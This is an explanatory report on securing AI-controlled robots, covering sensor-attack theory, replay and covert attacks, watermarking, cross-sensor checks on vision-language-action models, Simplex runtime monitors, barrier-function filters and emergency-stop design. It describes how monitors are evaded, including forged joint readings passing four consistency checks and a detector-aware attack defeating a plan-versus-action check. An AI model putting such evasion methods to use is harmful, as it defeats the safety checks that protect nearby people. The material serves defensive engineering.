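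Over the eight rounds, the defended robot reached its goal in 11 of 90 runs against attacks that had worked on an undefended one. It completed all eight runs that had the defence but no attack, so the filter did not interfere with normal walking. Some of the 90 runs involved false commands, so the result does not measure sensor checks alone. The result also comes from a single series of rounds with one simple task.

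### Which sensor is wrong?

If a cart's two range sensors measure the same distance as 5.0 and 9.0 metres, at least one of them is wrong, but the readings alone don't show which. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) separates detecting an attack from identifying the parts that the attacker controls. A machine that has to keep moving must also determine its true state, such as its position and speed.

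Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when a machine can recover its state despite false readings. They consider a linear system, in which doubling the state doubles the readings:

*x*(*t*+1) = *A* · *x*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *C* · *x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

The vector *x* is the state, *A* describes how it changes, *C* describes what each sensor measures, and *e* contains the attacker's additions. The entry in *e* is zero for a sound sensor and can be any number for a corrupted one. The machine can recover its state from *T* rounds of readings with any *q* sensors corrupted if and only if, for every *z* other than zero,

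|supp(*Cz*) ∪ supp(*CAz*) ∪ … ∪ supp(*CA*ᵀ⁻¹*z*)| > 2*q*

In this formula *z* is the difference between two possible states, the exponent is *T* − 1, and supp lists the sensors on which that difference shows up. Any two states must therefore give different readings on more than 2*q* sensors. *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* (2018) states the same condition as a requirement that the system remain observable after any 2*q* sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining sensors' readings over time are enough to work out its state.

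The factor of two arises because two different attacks can produce the same readings. Suppose two states would give different readings on only 2*q* sensors. If the first state is true, an attacker can falsify *q* of those sensors to fit the second. The machine would receive exactly the same readings if the second state were true and the attacker had falsified the other *q* to fit the first, so no amount of computation can tell the two cases apart.

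Suppose the cart now has three range sensors that read 5.0, 5.1 and 9.0 metres, and at most one is corrupted. The condition holds for *q* = 1 because any one sensor still measures the distance if the other two are removed. The first two readings agree to within normal error, so the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the readings contains only the third. The cart can take the distance as about 5.05 metres.

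If the attacker corrupts two sensors so that both read 9.0, the cart receives 5.0, 9.0 and 9.0. It still detects a disagreement, but the smallest explanation is now that the 5.0 reading is false. The cart discards its only sound sensor and drives on as if it had four more metres. For sensors that all measure the same distance, the limits are:

| Number of sensors | Corrupted sensors the cart can always detect | Corrupted sensors it can always correct for |
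|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

Adding sensors does not help if they measure the wrong quantity. Suppose a cart has a lidar, a camera that estimates distance, and a wheel-speed sensor. Without the lidar and camera, the cart can measure its speed but not its starting position, so it cannot calculate its current position. These three sensors are therefore too few to correct for even one false reading.

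Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems, in the mathematical sense, can tolerate the corruption of just under half their sensors, which is the best possible limit. This gives designers little assurance, because real machines have many special cases like the wheel-speed sensor. Searching for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the readings also becomes very slow as the number of sensors grows, so they offer a faster method that works under a stricter condition. But a robot with ten relevant sensors, up to four of them corrupted, has only 386 combinations to try.

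Later work has extended the result to nonlinear systems. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) again requires more than twice as many sensors as the attacker has corrupted. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) tries to get from an alarm to a usable estimate of the state. Its method beat earlier ones, especially in long attacks on several sensors, but the evidence comes only from a simulated cart balancing a pole.

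The weak point in practice is *q*, because it is an assumption about the attacker that nobody can measure. The theorem also counts sensors rather than attackers, so if one lamp can dazzle three identical lidars mounted side by side, the two extra lidars add no protection against it. A lidar, a radar and a bumper are harder to corrupt together.

### Attacks that no monitor can detect

Some attacks leave no trace in the readings at all. Pasqualetti and colleagues call an attack undetectable if the machine could have produced the same readings in normal operation, which they write as

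*y*(*x*₁, *u*, *t*) = *y*(*x*₂, 0, *t*)

The left side gives the readings from a starting state *x*₁ under the attack *u*, and the right side gives the readings from some starting state *x*₂ with no attack. If the two are equal at every moment, any monitor that uses only the readings produces the same output in both cases.

A covert attack can evade consistency checks. The attacker pushes the machine off course, calculates how the push will change each reading, and subtracts that change before the readings reach the monitor. Pasqualetti and colleagues designed an attack of this general kind on a model of a city's water network, in which a thief takes water from a reservoir without any change in the measurements.

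Such an attacker must control every sensor that would reveal the push and know exactly how the machine behaves. Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything. That assumption is right for finding the limits of a defence, but it exaggerates what most criminals can do. They also found that a monitor that tracks readings over time is much harder to deceive than one that checks each moment separately.

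A good simulator can replace much of that perfect knowledge. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, took control of a real Franka robot arm while sending its supervisor joint readings from a simulated arm that was doing the job correctly. They assumed that the attacker had got malicious software onto the robot's computer through a third-party package, without root access or stolen keys. SROS 2, the security system for ROS 2, was switched on, but it protected the false readings in transit just as it would have protected true ones.

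The team then ran the false readings past four kinds of check, 100 times each:

| Check on the joint readings | False readings that passed |
|---|---|
| Are position, speed and force within normal limits? | 98% |
| Does the speed match the change in position? | 100% |
| Do the joints tremble together as they do on a real arm? | 95% |
| Does a small model trained on real readings find them normal? | 87% |

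If the checks failed independently, about 81% of the attacks would pass all four. The attacker still had to imitate the tremor and friction of a real arm, because unrefined readings from the simulator passed the second check only 11% of the time and the third only 5%.

Shen and colleagues recommend that a trusted chip at the sensor sign each measurement, together with a counter, before it reaches the main computer. In their experiment, the supervisor also had no independent view of the arm. If a separate camera had been wired to another computer, the attacker would have had to forge a second set of data.

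### Replayed readings and secret disturbances

An attacker without a simulator can record a machine's readings during normal operation and replay them later. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, attacked the Siemens control systems of uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. One version recorded normal readings from the plant and played them back while it interfered with the centrifuges, so the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. The plant had no learned model, but a warehouse that supervises its robots from their reported readings is vulnerable to the same attack.

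Counters and timestamps stop a replay on the wire, but they do not help if the malicious software runs between the sensor and the point where the counter is added, as it did in Shen's experiment. A residual check may also miss the replay, because recorded readings from a steady process contain the right amount of noise and follow the same physical laws, so the predictions soon track them.

Engineers can expose a replay by adding a small secret disturbance, called a watermark, to the commands. The controller adds a random amount *e*[*t*] to each command and remembers it. If *z* is the reading that the sensor reports, the residual becomes

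*r*[*t*+1] = *z*[*t*+1] − *a* · *z*[*t*] − *b* · (*u*[*t*] + *e*[*t*])

A genuine reading contains the effect of *e*, which the subtraction removes, leaving a residual unrelated to the secret numbers. A recording contains the effects of earlier disturbances instead, so the average of *r* · *e* moves from zero to −*b* · *σₑ*², where *σₑ* is the typical size of the disturbance. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) explains that a larger disturbance makes a replay easier to detect but makes the machine perform worse.

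For the cart, secret speed changes of about 2 centimetres a second change the distance by 2 millimetres per check, while ordinary errors are ten times as large. The cart would need about 900 readings, or 90 seconds, before the average was three standard errors from zero and therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Doubling the disturbance cuts this to about 23 seconds. Few people would notice a cart varying its speed by 4 centimetres a second, but a comparable tremor would be unacceptable in a surgical robot.

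Some designs try to reduce this loss of performance. Somarakis and colleagues replace the random noise with randomly delayed copies of the controller's own estimate. In a numerical example of temperature control, they report that this can detect a replay and preserve performance about as well as ordinary noise, and possibly better. No design eliminates the loss, because a watermark is itself a disturbance, as *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) points out.

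Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that secret test signals, or watermarks, give no protection against the worst attacks. Covert attackers subtract only the effect of their own added input from the live readings, so the readings still show the response to the watermark. A watermark would probably not have caught Shen's attack either, because the simulated arm received the commands meant for the real one.

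Learned controllers that use cameras are also harder to check, because no short equation predicts the next picture. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) proposes training a second network to predict how a compressed version of the picture will change after each command. The checker can then look for the watermark's effect in the pictures.

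### Comparing different kinds of sensor

If an attacker can reach only one sensor, a different kind of sensor may reveal the deception. A defence in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) compares a vehicle's position calculated from lidar with its position calculated by adding up the movements measured by inertial sensors. When the two differ too much in direction or speed, the vehicle stops relying on the lidar and navigates by the inertial sensors. It cannot do so for long, because small inertial errors accumulate.

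Sabouri warns that attackers can defeat some spoofing detectors based on inertial sensors. Sabouri also cites a broad review of countermeasures that calls combinations of satellite, inertial and lidar data the most promising direction, but notes a lack of versions built specifically for four-legged robots. These robots work out their movement partly from their joint angles and from when each foot touches the ground, so attackers can also target the readings that should expose a false position.

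Merging camera and lidar data is not by itself a consistency check. Li and colleagues describe the frustum attack of 2022, which falsified only the lidar data but fooled all eight perception programs tested, including programs that combine the two sensors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes deceiving both sensors so that their false data indicate the same object. The attacker would have to estimate how the two sensors are aligned and make both false signals arrive within a short time window, which is much harder than shining a lamp.

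Wang, Xu and Li (2026) report the most thorough recent test of a cross-sensor defence for VLAs in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They studied adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to confuse a vision model. They found that many patches that work across tasks disturb the model's picture of the robot's own arm, either by hiding it or by suggesting a second arm elsewhere.

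The defence uses the joint sensors, the arm's dimensions and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the picture. It then finds where the VLA's internal features look most like a robot arm. If these locations are too far apart, it raises an alarm and masks the parts of the picture that contribute most to the mismatch. The defence does not require retraining the VLA.

OpenVLA, controlling a real robot arm, put a toy duck into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts without an adversarial patch and in 5 of 20 with one. With the defence added, it detected the patch in all 20 attacked attempts, and the arm completed the task in 16 of them.

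Wang and colleagues also tested two attackers who knew about the defence. One tried to leave the arm's visual features intact, and the other used full knowledge of the detector to design patches that kept its score low. Patches that met either goal did little more harm than random noise. These results are encouraging, but both tests used one VLA, one group of simulated tasks and variants of one attack.

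The number of false alarms is less certain, because the simulated detection tests used only 1,120 pictures without an attack for each VLA. A detector that raised no false alarms in these tests could still raise them on up to about 0.27% of such pictures, which would mean nearly 100 an hour at ten checks a second.

A check that detects simple attacks well can fail against an attacker who knows about it. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, examined a different kind of check, which compares a VLA's written plan with the movement that follows. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the check scored 0.996 against simple corruption of the plan. The score fell to 0.493 when the attacker took the check into account. A buyer should therefore give little weight to a detection rate from a test in which the attacker did not know about the detector.

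Wang's defence also covers only part of what a robot needs to know. A patch that hid a child but didn't change the arm's appearance would pass the check, since the arm would still appear where the joint sensors place it. And the defence relies on the joint readings being true. Shen and colleagues forged such readings and replaced the final camera picture with a synthetic one that showed the finished job. They consider it impractical for now to forge live video from several cameras at once, so a supervisor who checks the video throughout the job is harder to deceive than one who checks only the last picture.

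## Independent limits on what any command can do

Some forged readings will pass every consistency check, and some logins will leak. An engineer can still limit the damage by putting a final check between the computers and the motors that keeps every command within set limits. For example, if a kitchen robot's motor circuits cap its speed at a slow walking pace near people, the cap applies whether a command comes from the owner, a thief or a faulty model.

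### A check that no command can avoid

The idea comes from shared mainframes. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine, and some of them would write their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt to use a file, program or device with a list of what that user may do. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, check every attempt (including those by the operating system itself), and be small enough to analyse and test.

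Security engineers call the second condition complete mediation. It covers startup, shutdown and repair as well as normal work, so a robot that drops its speed limit in maintenance mode does not meet it. An intruder could get around the limit by switching the robot to that mode. The principle also discourages relying on old approvals, because a movement that was safe when a model approved it may be dangerous half a second later if someone has walked into its path.

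On a robot, the natural place for such a check is just before the motor circuits, because every movement command must eventually reach them.

### The model as the gate

Failure-First, whose testers rebooted a companion robot by guessing its PIN, proposes cryptographic authentication between the model and the actuators, so that every command to a motor has provably passed through the model. The model's computer could attach a message authentication code to each command the model approves, and the motor circuits would reject any command without a valid code.

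This would stop attackers from driving the robot without the model's approval through routes such as a stolen token, an open bridge or a forged bus message. The testers could still have rebooted their robot, though, because a reboot is not a motor command.

Speed is the first difficulty. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, timed a VLA called π0.5 on a laptop processor. One call took 343 milliseconds, or 177 after some trimming, and produced ten short movements. A robot moving at 2 metres a second travels 35 to 69 centimetres in that time. That is too slow for a leg controller, so the model can approve only the plan. Other software turns the plan into motor commands, and an intruder who controls that software can send any commands under the model's approval.

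The model can also approve an unsafe command. A code shows only that a command passed through the model. Printed signs and false sensor readings have fooled many models, and no one can test a model thoroughly enough to rule out such errors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that commercial aviation requires strict safety evidence for any failure more likely than once in a billion flight hours, and that the complexity of neural networks often prevents any rigorous guarantee about them.

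A model that must approve every command is a single point of failure. If it crashes, nobody can move the robot arm off a trapped hand. An intruder who gains root access to the model's computer can use its key to approve their own commands.

The alternative is to keep the authenticated path to the motors but put a simple safety monitor at the end of it, below the model and every other source of commands. Anderson's conditions show the difference:

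| Condition | Safety-trained model as gate | Simple monitor above the motors |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tamper with it | Hard: updates, saved notes and prompts all affect it | Easier: a fixed program that technicians change only at the machine |
| Every command passes through it | Plans do, but most motor commands do not | Yes, if there is no other path to the motors |
| People can analyse and test it fully | No | Yes, if its rules are few and simple |

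The monitor can only check movement, so the model is still needed to refuse requests based on what they mean.

### A simple controller that can take over

In May 2016 a student pilot fainted in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn of nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the student to recover. A system called Auto GCAS then calculated that the student's aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

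Hobbs and colleagues use this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a machine while it operates and changes or replaces commands that would make it unsafe. The monitor can do this without information about why the commands are unsafe. Just as Auto GCAS did not have to detect that the pilot was unconscious, a robot's monitor does not have to detect that a thief is controlling the robot. Engineers also don't have to verify the monitor again each time the main controller changes, for example when an owner replaces the model.

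The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a paper that the computer scientist Lui Sha published in 2001. It has three parts:

1. A complex controller does the work well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. On a delivery robot, this could be a VLA.
2. A simple controller can do little except keep the machine safe, for example by braking in a straight line. Engineers can test it exhaustively.
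3. A switching rule decides which controller's output reaches the motors.

Engineers have used Simplex in pacemakers, remote-controlled cars and aircraft electronics. Its success depends mostly on the switching rule, which has to hand over to the simple controller while that controller can still save the machine. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no driver could avoid a crash. The switching rule therefore has to keep the machine inside a smaller set of states from which it can still stop.

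For a robot moving at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 2 metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, this gives

2 × 0.2 + 2² / (2 × 4) = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 metres

The robot also moves between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common remedy of adding a margin for the furthest the machine could go in one time step. With ten checks a second, that is another 0.2 metres, so this robot should switch to braking when a person is 1.1 metres away.

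Safe states are much harder to calculate in advance for an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air, than for a vehicle braking in a straight line. A computer can instead simulate the escape manoeuvre during the flight and switch to it if the simulation comes too close to danger. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation so that engineers do not have to prove the backup controller safe beforehand. In one of its case studies, neural networks flew groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. Such a proof assumes that the aircraft behaves as the computer's model predicts. The architecture also moves some of the trust from the backup controller to the checking program, which has to be correct and fast.

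### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Simplex replaces the model's command completely. A control barrier function lets the monitor make the smallest change that keeps the machine safe. Engineers choose a number *h* that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit, such as the distance to a person less a minimum gap. The monitor then allows only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* · *h*

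In words, the margin *h* may fall no faster than *α* times its current value, where *α* is a fixed positive number. If *α* is 2 per second, a robot with a margin of 1 metre may approach at up to 2 metres a second. At half a metre it may approach at 1 metre a second, and at 10 centimetres at only 0.2. The margin can shrink towards zero but never pass it, since

*h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0) · e^(−*αt*)

The monitor chooses the command closest to the model's from among those that meet the condition. If the model commands 2 metres a second when the margin is 0.6 metres, the monitor reduces the speed to 1.2 metres a second. If the model commands the robot to back away, the monitor leaves the command unchanged.

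The guarantee holds only if the brakes can slow the robot as quickly as the limit requires. A robot that follows this limit at speed *v* has to slow down at a rate of *α* · *v*. With *α* at 2 and a speed of 2 metres a second, that is 4 metres per second squared, exactly what the brakes in the example can deliver. With *α* at 3, the required rate would be 6, and the robot would overshoot. The 0.2-second delay needs a separate allowance of 0.4 metres at 2 metres a second.

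These filters can also chatter near the limit, meaning that their output flips rapidly between commands. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives this as one reason to prefer Simplex on small computers with strict deadlines. Simplex can avoid rapid switching by staying with the simple controller until the machine meets a set condition for switching back.

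### One false metre

Suppose a person steps out from behind a shelf 0.8 metres in front of the robot from the braking example. The robot needs 0.9 metres to stop, so even a perfect monitor cannot prevent contact if the person stands still. But the monitor brakes at once, which slows the robot from 2 metres a second to about 0.9 by the time it hits the person.

Now suppose an attacker adds 1 metre to the distance reading. The monitor receives 1.8 metres, well outside its limit of 1.1, and lets the robot continue at full speed. By the time the reading falls to 1.1 metres, the true distance is 10 centimetres. Although the monitor's program works correctly throughout, the robot hits the person before the brakes act. The collision has five times the energy of the one with true readings.

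Engineers can subtract the largest expected sensor error from every distance reading. This works for an ordinary error of 5 centimetres. If an attacker could add a metre to the readings, allowing for that error would mean braking more than 2 metres from every obstacle, and the robot could hardly use a normal corridor.

A better defence is to give the monitor its own sensors, of a different kind from the model's. Standard designs do not necessarily do this. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a version of Simplex in which the complex and safety controllers receive the same sensor data. This design gives reasonable protection against a bug in the complex controller, but one false reading can mislead both.

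The monitor also needs its own computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex protects a machine only if the safety controller and the switching rule run in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the complex controller, one crash can stop all three, and an intruder with root access could stop them on purpose.

In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) moved the safety controller and switching rule to a separate trusted chip. They tested this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls unless a motor keeps correcting it. They took over the main controller and sent the motor full voltage to topple the pole. The switching rule detected the danger from the pole's movement after 100 milliseconds. A second check on the chip timed the control program and could detect added code within 5.7 microseconds.

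That second check suits only programs whose timing hardly varies. The pendulum's program took about 5 microseconds per cycle, varying by a few tenths, while a language model's running time depends on how much text it processes and generates. Mohan and colleagues also assumed that nobody updates the system remotely, which is untrue of most robots today. The first check is easier to apply to AI-controlled machines because it depends only on the movement. The trusted chip must still block remote changes, since an attacker who rewrites the monitor can remove every limit.

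The last requirement is that the machine must stop if the monitor loses power. If the monitor shares a power supply with the main computer, a fault or an intruder can switch the monitor off while the motors keep running. The usual solution is a brake that springs hold closed unless the monitor supplies current to open it.

### Tests on robots with learned controllers

The defences for AI-controlled robots that Liu and colleagues surveyed were concentrated at this stage, in checks on actions and on the running machine. *VLSA* (2025) added a barrier-function filter called AEGIS to existing VLAs without retraining them. Its test, SafeLIBERO, in which a simulated arm does household tasks with obstacles in the way, has become a common benchmark.

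*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extended the protection from the hand to the whole arm and anything it holds. The filter builds *h* from a map of the occupied space by solving Poisson's equation. The resulting function is smooth, zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. Mapping the whole workspace at 1-centimetre resolution took about 260 milliseconds per update, too slow to keep up with a moving person, so the team combined a coarse map of the workspace with a fine map of the task area, which took 8.5 milliseconds.

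Agarwal's filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and keeps them away from a sixth around the hazard, which it follows with a camera. Both filters worked with π0.5:

| Test | Collisions, without → with filter | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulated obstacles | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |
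| Agarwal, simulated moving hazards | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
| Agarwal, real arm, 16 attempts each | 11 → 3 | 13 → 11 | Not reported |

The simulations strongly support the filters. Agarwal's collision figures understate the benefit because they count any disturbance of the hazard by more than 1 millimetre as a collision. When only recorded contact between robot and hazard is counted, the rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. The real-arm result also favours the filters but is small.

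The averages obscure some task failures. On the tasks in which Wilkinson's team varied the target object, completion fell from 49.5% to 39% with the filter. The VLA often kept trying to pick up an object that the filter prevented the arm from touching. In a test with stationary obstacles, the share of attempts that avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% with a version of Agarwal's filter. The VLA receives no information about the filter's corrections while it carries out a batch of movements, so it cannot plan a way around the obstacle.

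Stricter protection can also reduce the number of tasks a robot completes. When Wilkinson and colleagues tested AEGIS in their own set-up, it completed 68.1% of tasks, compared with 55.5% for their filter, but had three times as many collisions. The two filters completed almost the same share of tasks without a collision, so most of the extra successes with AEGIS involved hitting something and would not justify the loss of safety for a robot near people.

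None of these tests included an attacker, and some of the designs would be weak against one. In Agarwal's system, a vision-language model names the hazard at the start of each task. In 6 of 624 simulated attempts, it gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded the wrong object. An attacker might cause the same mistake with a printed label. Agarwal also reports that when the filter's calculation had no solution, the filter let the command through unchanged and recorded the event. That may be tolerable in an experiment, but a product should brake instead, because an attacker would look for situations with no solution.

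*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) saves computing time by guiding the filter with the VLA's own attention, a measure of which parts of the picture influence its output. But this makes the filter depend on the model it is meant to limit, so a backdoor that makes the VLA ignore a person could make the filter ignore that person too.

Wilkinson's real-arm demonstration came closer to independence. Two lidars and two stereo cameras fed the map, and the filter ran 150 times a second while the VLA ran ten. The arm finished its task twice and kept clear of a person and a ball that repeatedly entered the workspace. The team gives no failure rate for these intrusions. The filter's guarantee also holds only if the map never shows an obstacle as smaller than it is, and an attacker with a laser would try to break that assumption.

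### Harm at a harmless speed

A robot can do a lot of harm while moving slowly and touching nobody. It can put the wrong tablets in a patient's cup, leave a gas tap open or unlock a door for a burglar. A monitor that checks only speed and distance would allow all of these actions.

A monitor enforces only the limits its designers specified, and this also applies to machines without a learned model. Stuxnet made motors run at 1,410 hertz and then at 2 hertz, when their normal range was 807 to 1,210 hertz. Mohan and colleagues note that a Simplex system would have stopped this only if its designers had thought to monitor the frequency.

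Physical rules can guard against some dangers that depend on what a machine is acting on. The fruit-cutting robot with the backdoor could cut a hand with much the same movement that cuts an apple, so a speed limit would not have helped. A rule that locks the knife whenever anyone is within reach would have helped, and it would work without identifying whether the object on the board is fruit.

Other rules, such as a requirement to do steps in a certain order, are harder to enforce this way. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trained filters to enforce rules that people state in words, including rules about order. The filters worked more reliably when they were given the true positions of objects than when they had to work from camera images. With images, collision rates stayed high on two of the tasks, grabbing and wiping. A learned filter may catch errors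 that a simple monitor misses, but it fails Anderson's third condition for the same reason as the VLA, so it should be layered above the simple monitor rather than replace it.

Safety training matters in a physical machine because only a system that takes account of meaning can refuse to hand a child a bottle of bleach. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend combining checks on meaning with run-time checks and hardware safeguards. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

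### A design for one shared-workspace arm

In this example, a robot arm fits parts into car brakes at a bench where a person also works. A vision-language-action model (VLA) chooses the arm's movements, a motion controller turns them into joint commands, and managers can adjust the job through a cloud account. The design below is meant to keep the arm from striking the worker even if an intruder controls the VLA, the cloud account and the main computer.

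The monitor is a small separate computer on the only cable to the motor circuits. It adds an authentication code to every command it passes, and the motor circuits reject commands without one. It has no network connection. To change its limits, a technician has to turn a key at the arm and then repeat the acceptance test. Maintenance mode lowers the speed limit and never removes it.

A laser scanner at the edge of the bench and a pressure mat on the floor locate the worker. Both connect directly to the monitor, which uses the shorter of the two measured distances, so an attacker has to deceive both sensors to hide the worker. A second set of angle sensors in the joints gives the monitor its own measurement of the arm's position and speed.

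The monitor also has to allow for whatever the arm is holding. When Wilkinson's team left the held object out of their filter, the rate of collision-free attempts fell from 91.2% to 76.7%. Their system measured the object with cameras. So that it doesn't have to trust cameras, this monitor assumes the arm always holds the longest part used at the bench and measures from that part's tip.

The worker may walk towards the arm while it brakes, so the required distance is

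*D* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) + *w* · (*t* + *v*/*a*) + *e*

where *w* is the worker's walking speed and *e* the sensor error. Take a delay of 0.1 seconds, braking at 5 metres per second squared, a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second and an error of 10 centimetres. At 1 metre a second the arm needs 0.78 metres, and at 0.25 metres a second it needs 0.37. The monitor can therefore use three zones:

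| Distance to the worker | Arm's speed limit |
|---|---|
| More than 0.78 m | 1 m/s |
| 0.37 to 0.78 m | 0.25 m/s |
| Less than 0.37 m | Stop |

An engineer can test these rules completely in a way that nobody can test the VLA. The worker loses some convenience, since the arm stops whenever they lean in close. The parts of the system then divide as follows:

| Part | Must it be trustworthy to prevent a collision? | Reason |
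|---|---|---|
| Monitor and its program | Yes | It enforces every limit |
| Scanner and floor mat | At least one of them | The monitor uses the shorter distance |
| Second joint sensors | Yes | They give the arm's true speed and position |
| Motor circuits and brakes | Yes | They have to carry out a stop |
| Technician with the key | Yes | The key allows changes to the limits |
| VLA, its cameras and its updates | No | The monitor limits whatever the VLA requests |
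| Motion controller and middleware | No | Their commands also pass through the monitor |
| Cloud account and settings page | No | Neither can change the limits |

The trusted parts are few, but they include the numbers used to set the limits as well as the hardware. If the brakes wear until they deliver 3 metres per second squared instead of 5, the arm needs 1.06 metres to stop from full speed, and the 0.78-metre limit is no longer safe. The technician therefore has to measure the braking regularly.

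Under these assumptions, an intruder who controls all the untrusted parts cannot drive the arm into the worker. They can still make the arm drop a heavy part on the worker's foot, because the monitor does not control the gripper. They can also make it assemble car brakes incorrectly while staying within the permitted speed, and this can continue until somebody inspects a brake.

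## Emergency stops and attacks that work by stopping the machine

The monitor on the brake-assembly bench protects the worker mainly by stopping the arm, which works because a stopped arm rarely hurts anyone. Some other machines can injure people when they stop. Even a stop that injures no one may help an attacker who wants a factory to lose a day's work.

### Where a machine can safely stop

A safe state is a condition a machine can enter when something fails without causing harm. It differs from one machine to another:

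| Machine | What a sudden halt can do | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Usually nothing, unless it has trapped someone | Brake and keep hold of the load |
| Walking humanoid | Make it fall on a person nearby | Crouch or sit, then cut the power |
| Drone | Make it drop out of the air | Hover, then land or fly home |
| Car on a motorway | Leave it standing in front of fast traffic | Slow down with warning lights on and pull off the road |
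| Window cleaner held by suction | Make it fall if the pump stops too | Stop the wheels, keep the pump running and alert the owner |

For the HOBOT window cleaner, whose suction an outsider could switch off, the "off" command was itself the dangerous one.

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that cutting the power normally makes a fixed arm safe but makes a humanoid fall, which may be worse than the danger that prompted the stop. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at

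√(3 · 9.81 · 1.7) ≈ 7 metres a second

or about 25 km/h. ISO is drafting a safety standard for industrial robots of this kind, which need active control to stay balanced. To crouch, such a robot needs power, joint readings and working balance software for another second or two. Its backup controller is therefore more complicated than a brake, and an intruder who disables any of those parts can make the robot fall.

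The safe state can also change during a job. A robot arm carrying a pan is safer if it freezes than if it lets go, but an arm that has pinned someone's hand has to let go. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that make models slow or unresponsive, lists collisions, dropped loads and unfinished movements among the possible results when a robot stalls or acts late.

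Designers also have to assume that an attacker will trigger the fallback on purpose. If a delivery drone always flies home along the same route when it loses its radio link, a thief can jam the link and wait along that route. Flying home usually depends on satellite positioning, which the thief can jam too, so the drone needs a way to land using only its own sensors.

### Refuse when in doubt, or stop when in doubt

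Engineers call a design fail-safe if a failure leaves it in a state that protects people, and fail-secure if that state keeps intruders out. When the power fails, a fail-safe lock on a fire exit opens, while a fail-secure lock on a medicine store stays shut.

Two sound rules conflict when a machine receives a stop request from an unknown sender. A security engineer would have the machine ignore any message it cannot authenticate, but a safety engineer would have it stop, because the sender may have noticed a danger that the machine has missed.

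If failing to stop in a real emergency would do a thousand times as much harm as a needless stop, it is better for the machine to obey any stop request that has more than about a 0.1% chance of being genuine. A machine that follows this rule will also obey almost every false request. The calculation changes if stopping is itself dangerous, as it is for a drone above a crowd.

Many buildings avoid the conflict with a fire door that anyone can push open from inside but nobody can open from outside without a key. The same approach suits most machines on the ground, letting anyone nearby stop them but only authorised people restart them.

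### A stop button that works by radio

An emergency stop that works from a distance is harder to protect from misuse without delaying the people who need it. Suppose a warehouse has 40 carts that can be stopped with a phone app, and one is rolling towards someone at 2 metres a second. If the app needs a login that takes five seconds, the cart travels 10 metres before a visitor can stop it, and a visitor without an account cannot stop it at all. Removing the login would let a stranger in the car park stop all 40 carts.

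Anyone on the Vision 60 robot's Wi-Fi could trigger its emergency stop. An intruder could also disconnect the real operator and, as INCIBE notes, prevent them from regaining control.

The usual solution has four parts. The first is a button on the machine that anyone can press, wired directly to the brakes or the safety monitor so that it works even if the main computer has crashed or an intruder controls it. The button gives an attacker little extra power, since someone close enough to press it could also block the cart's way. But a person has to reach it, which may be impossible or dangerous when the machine is moving.

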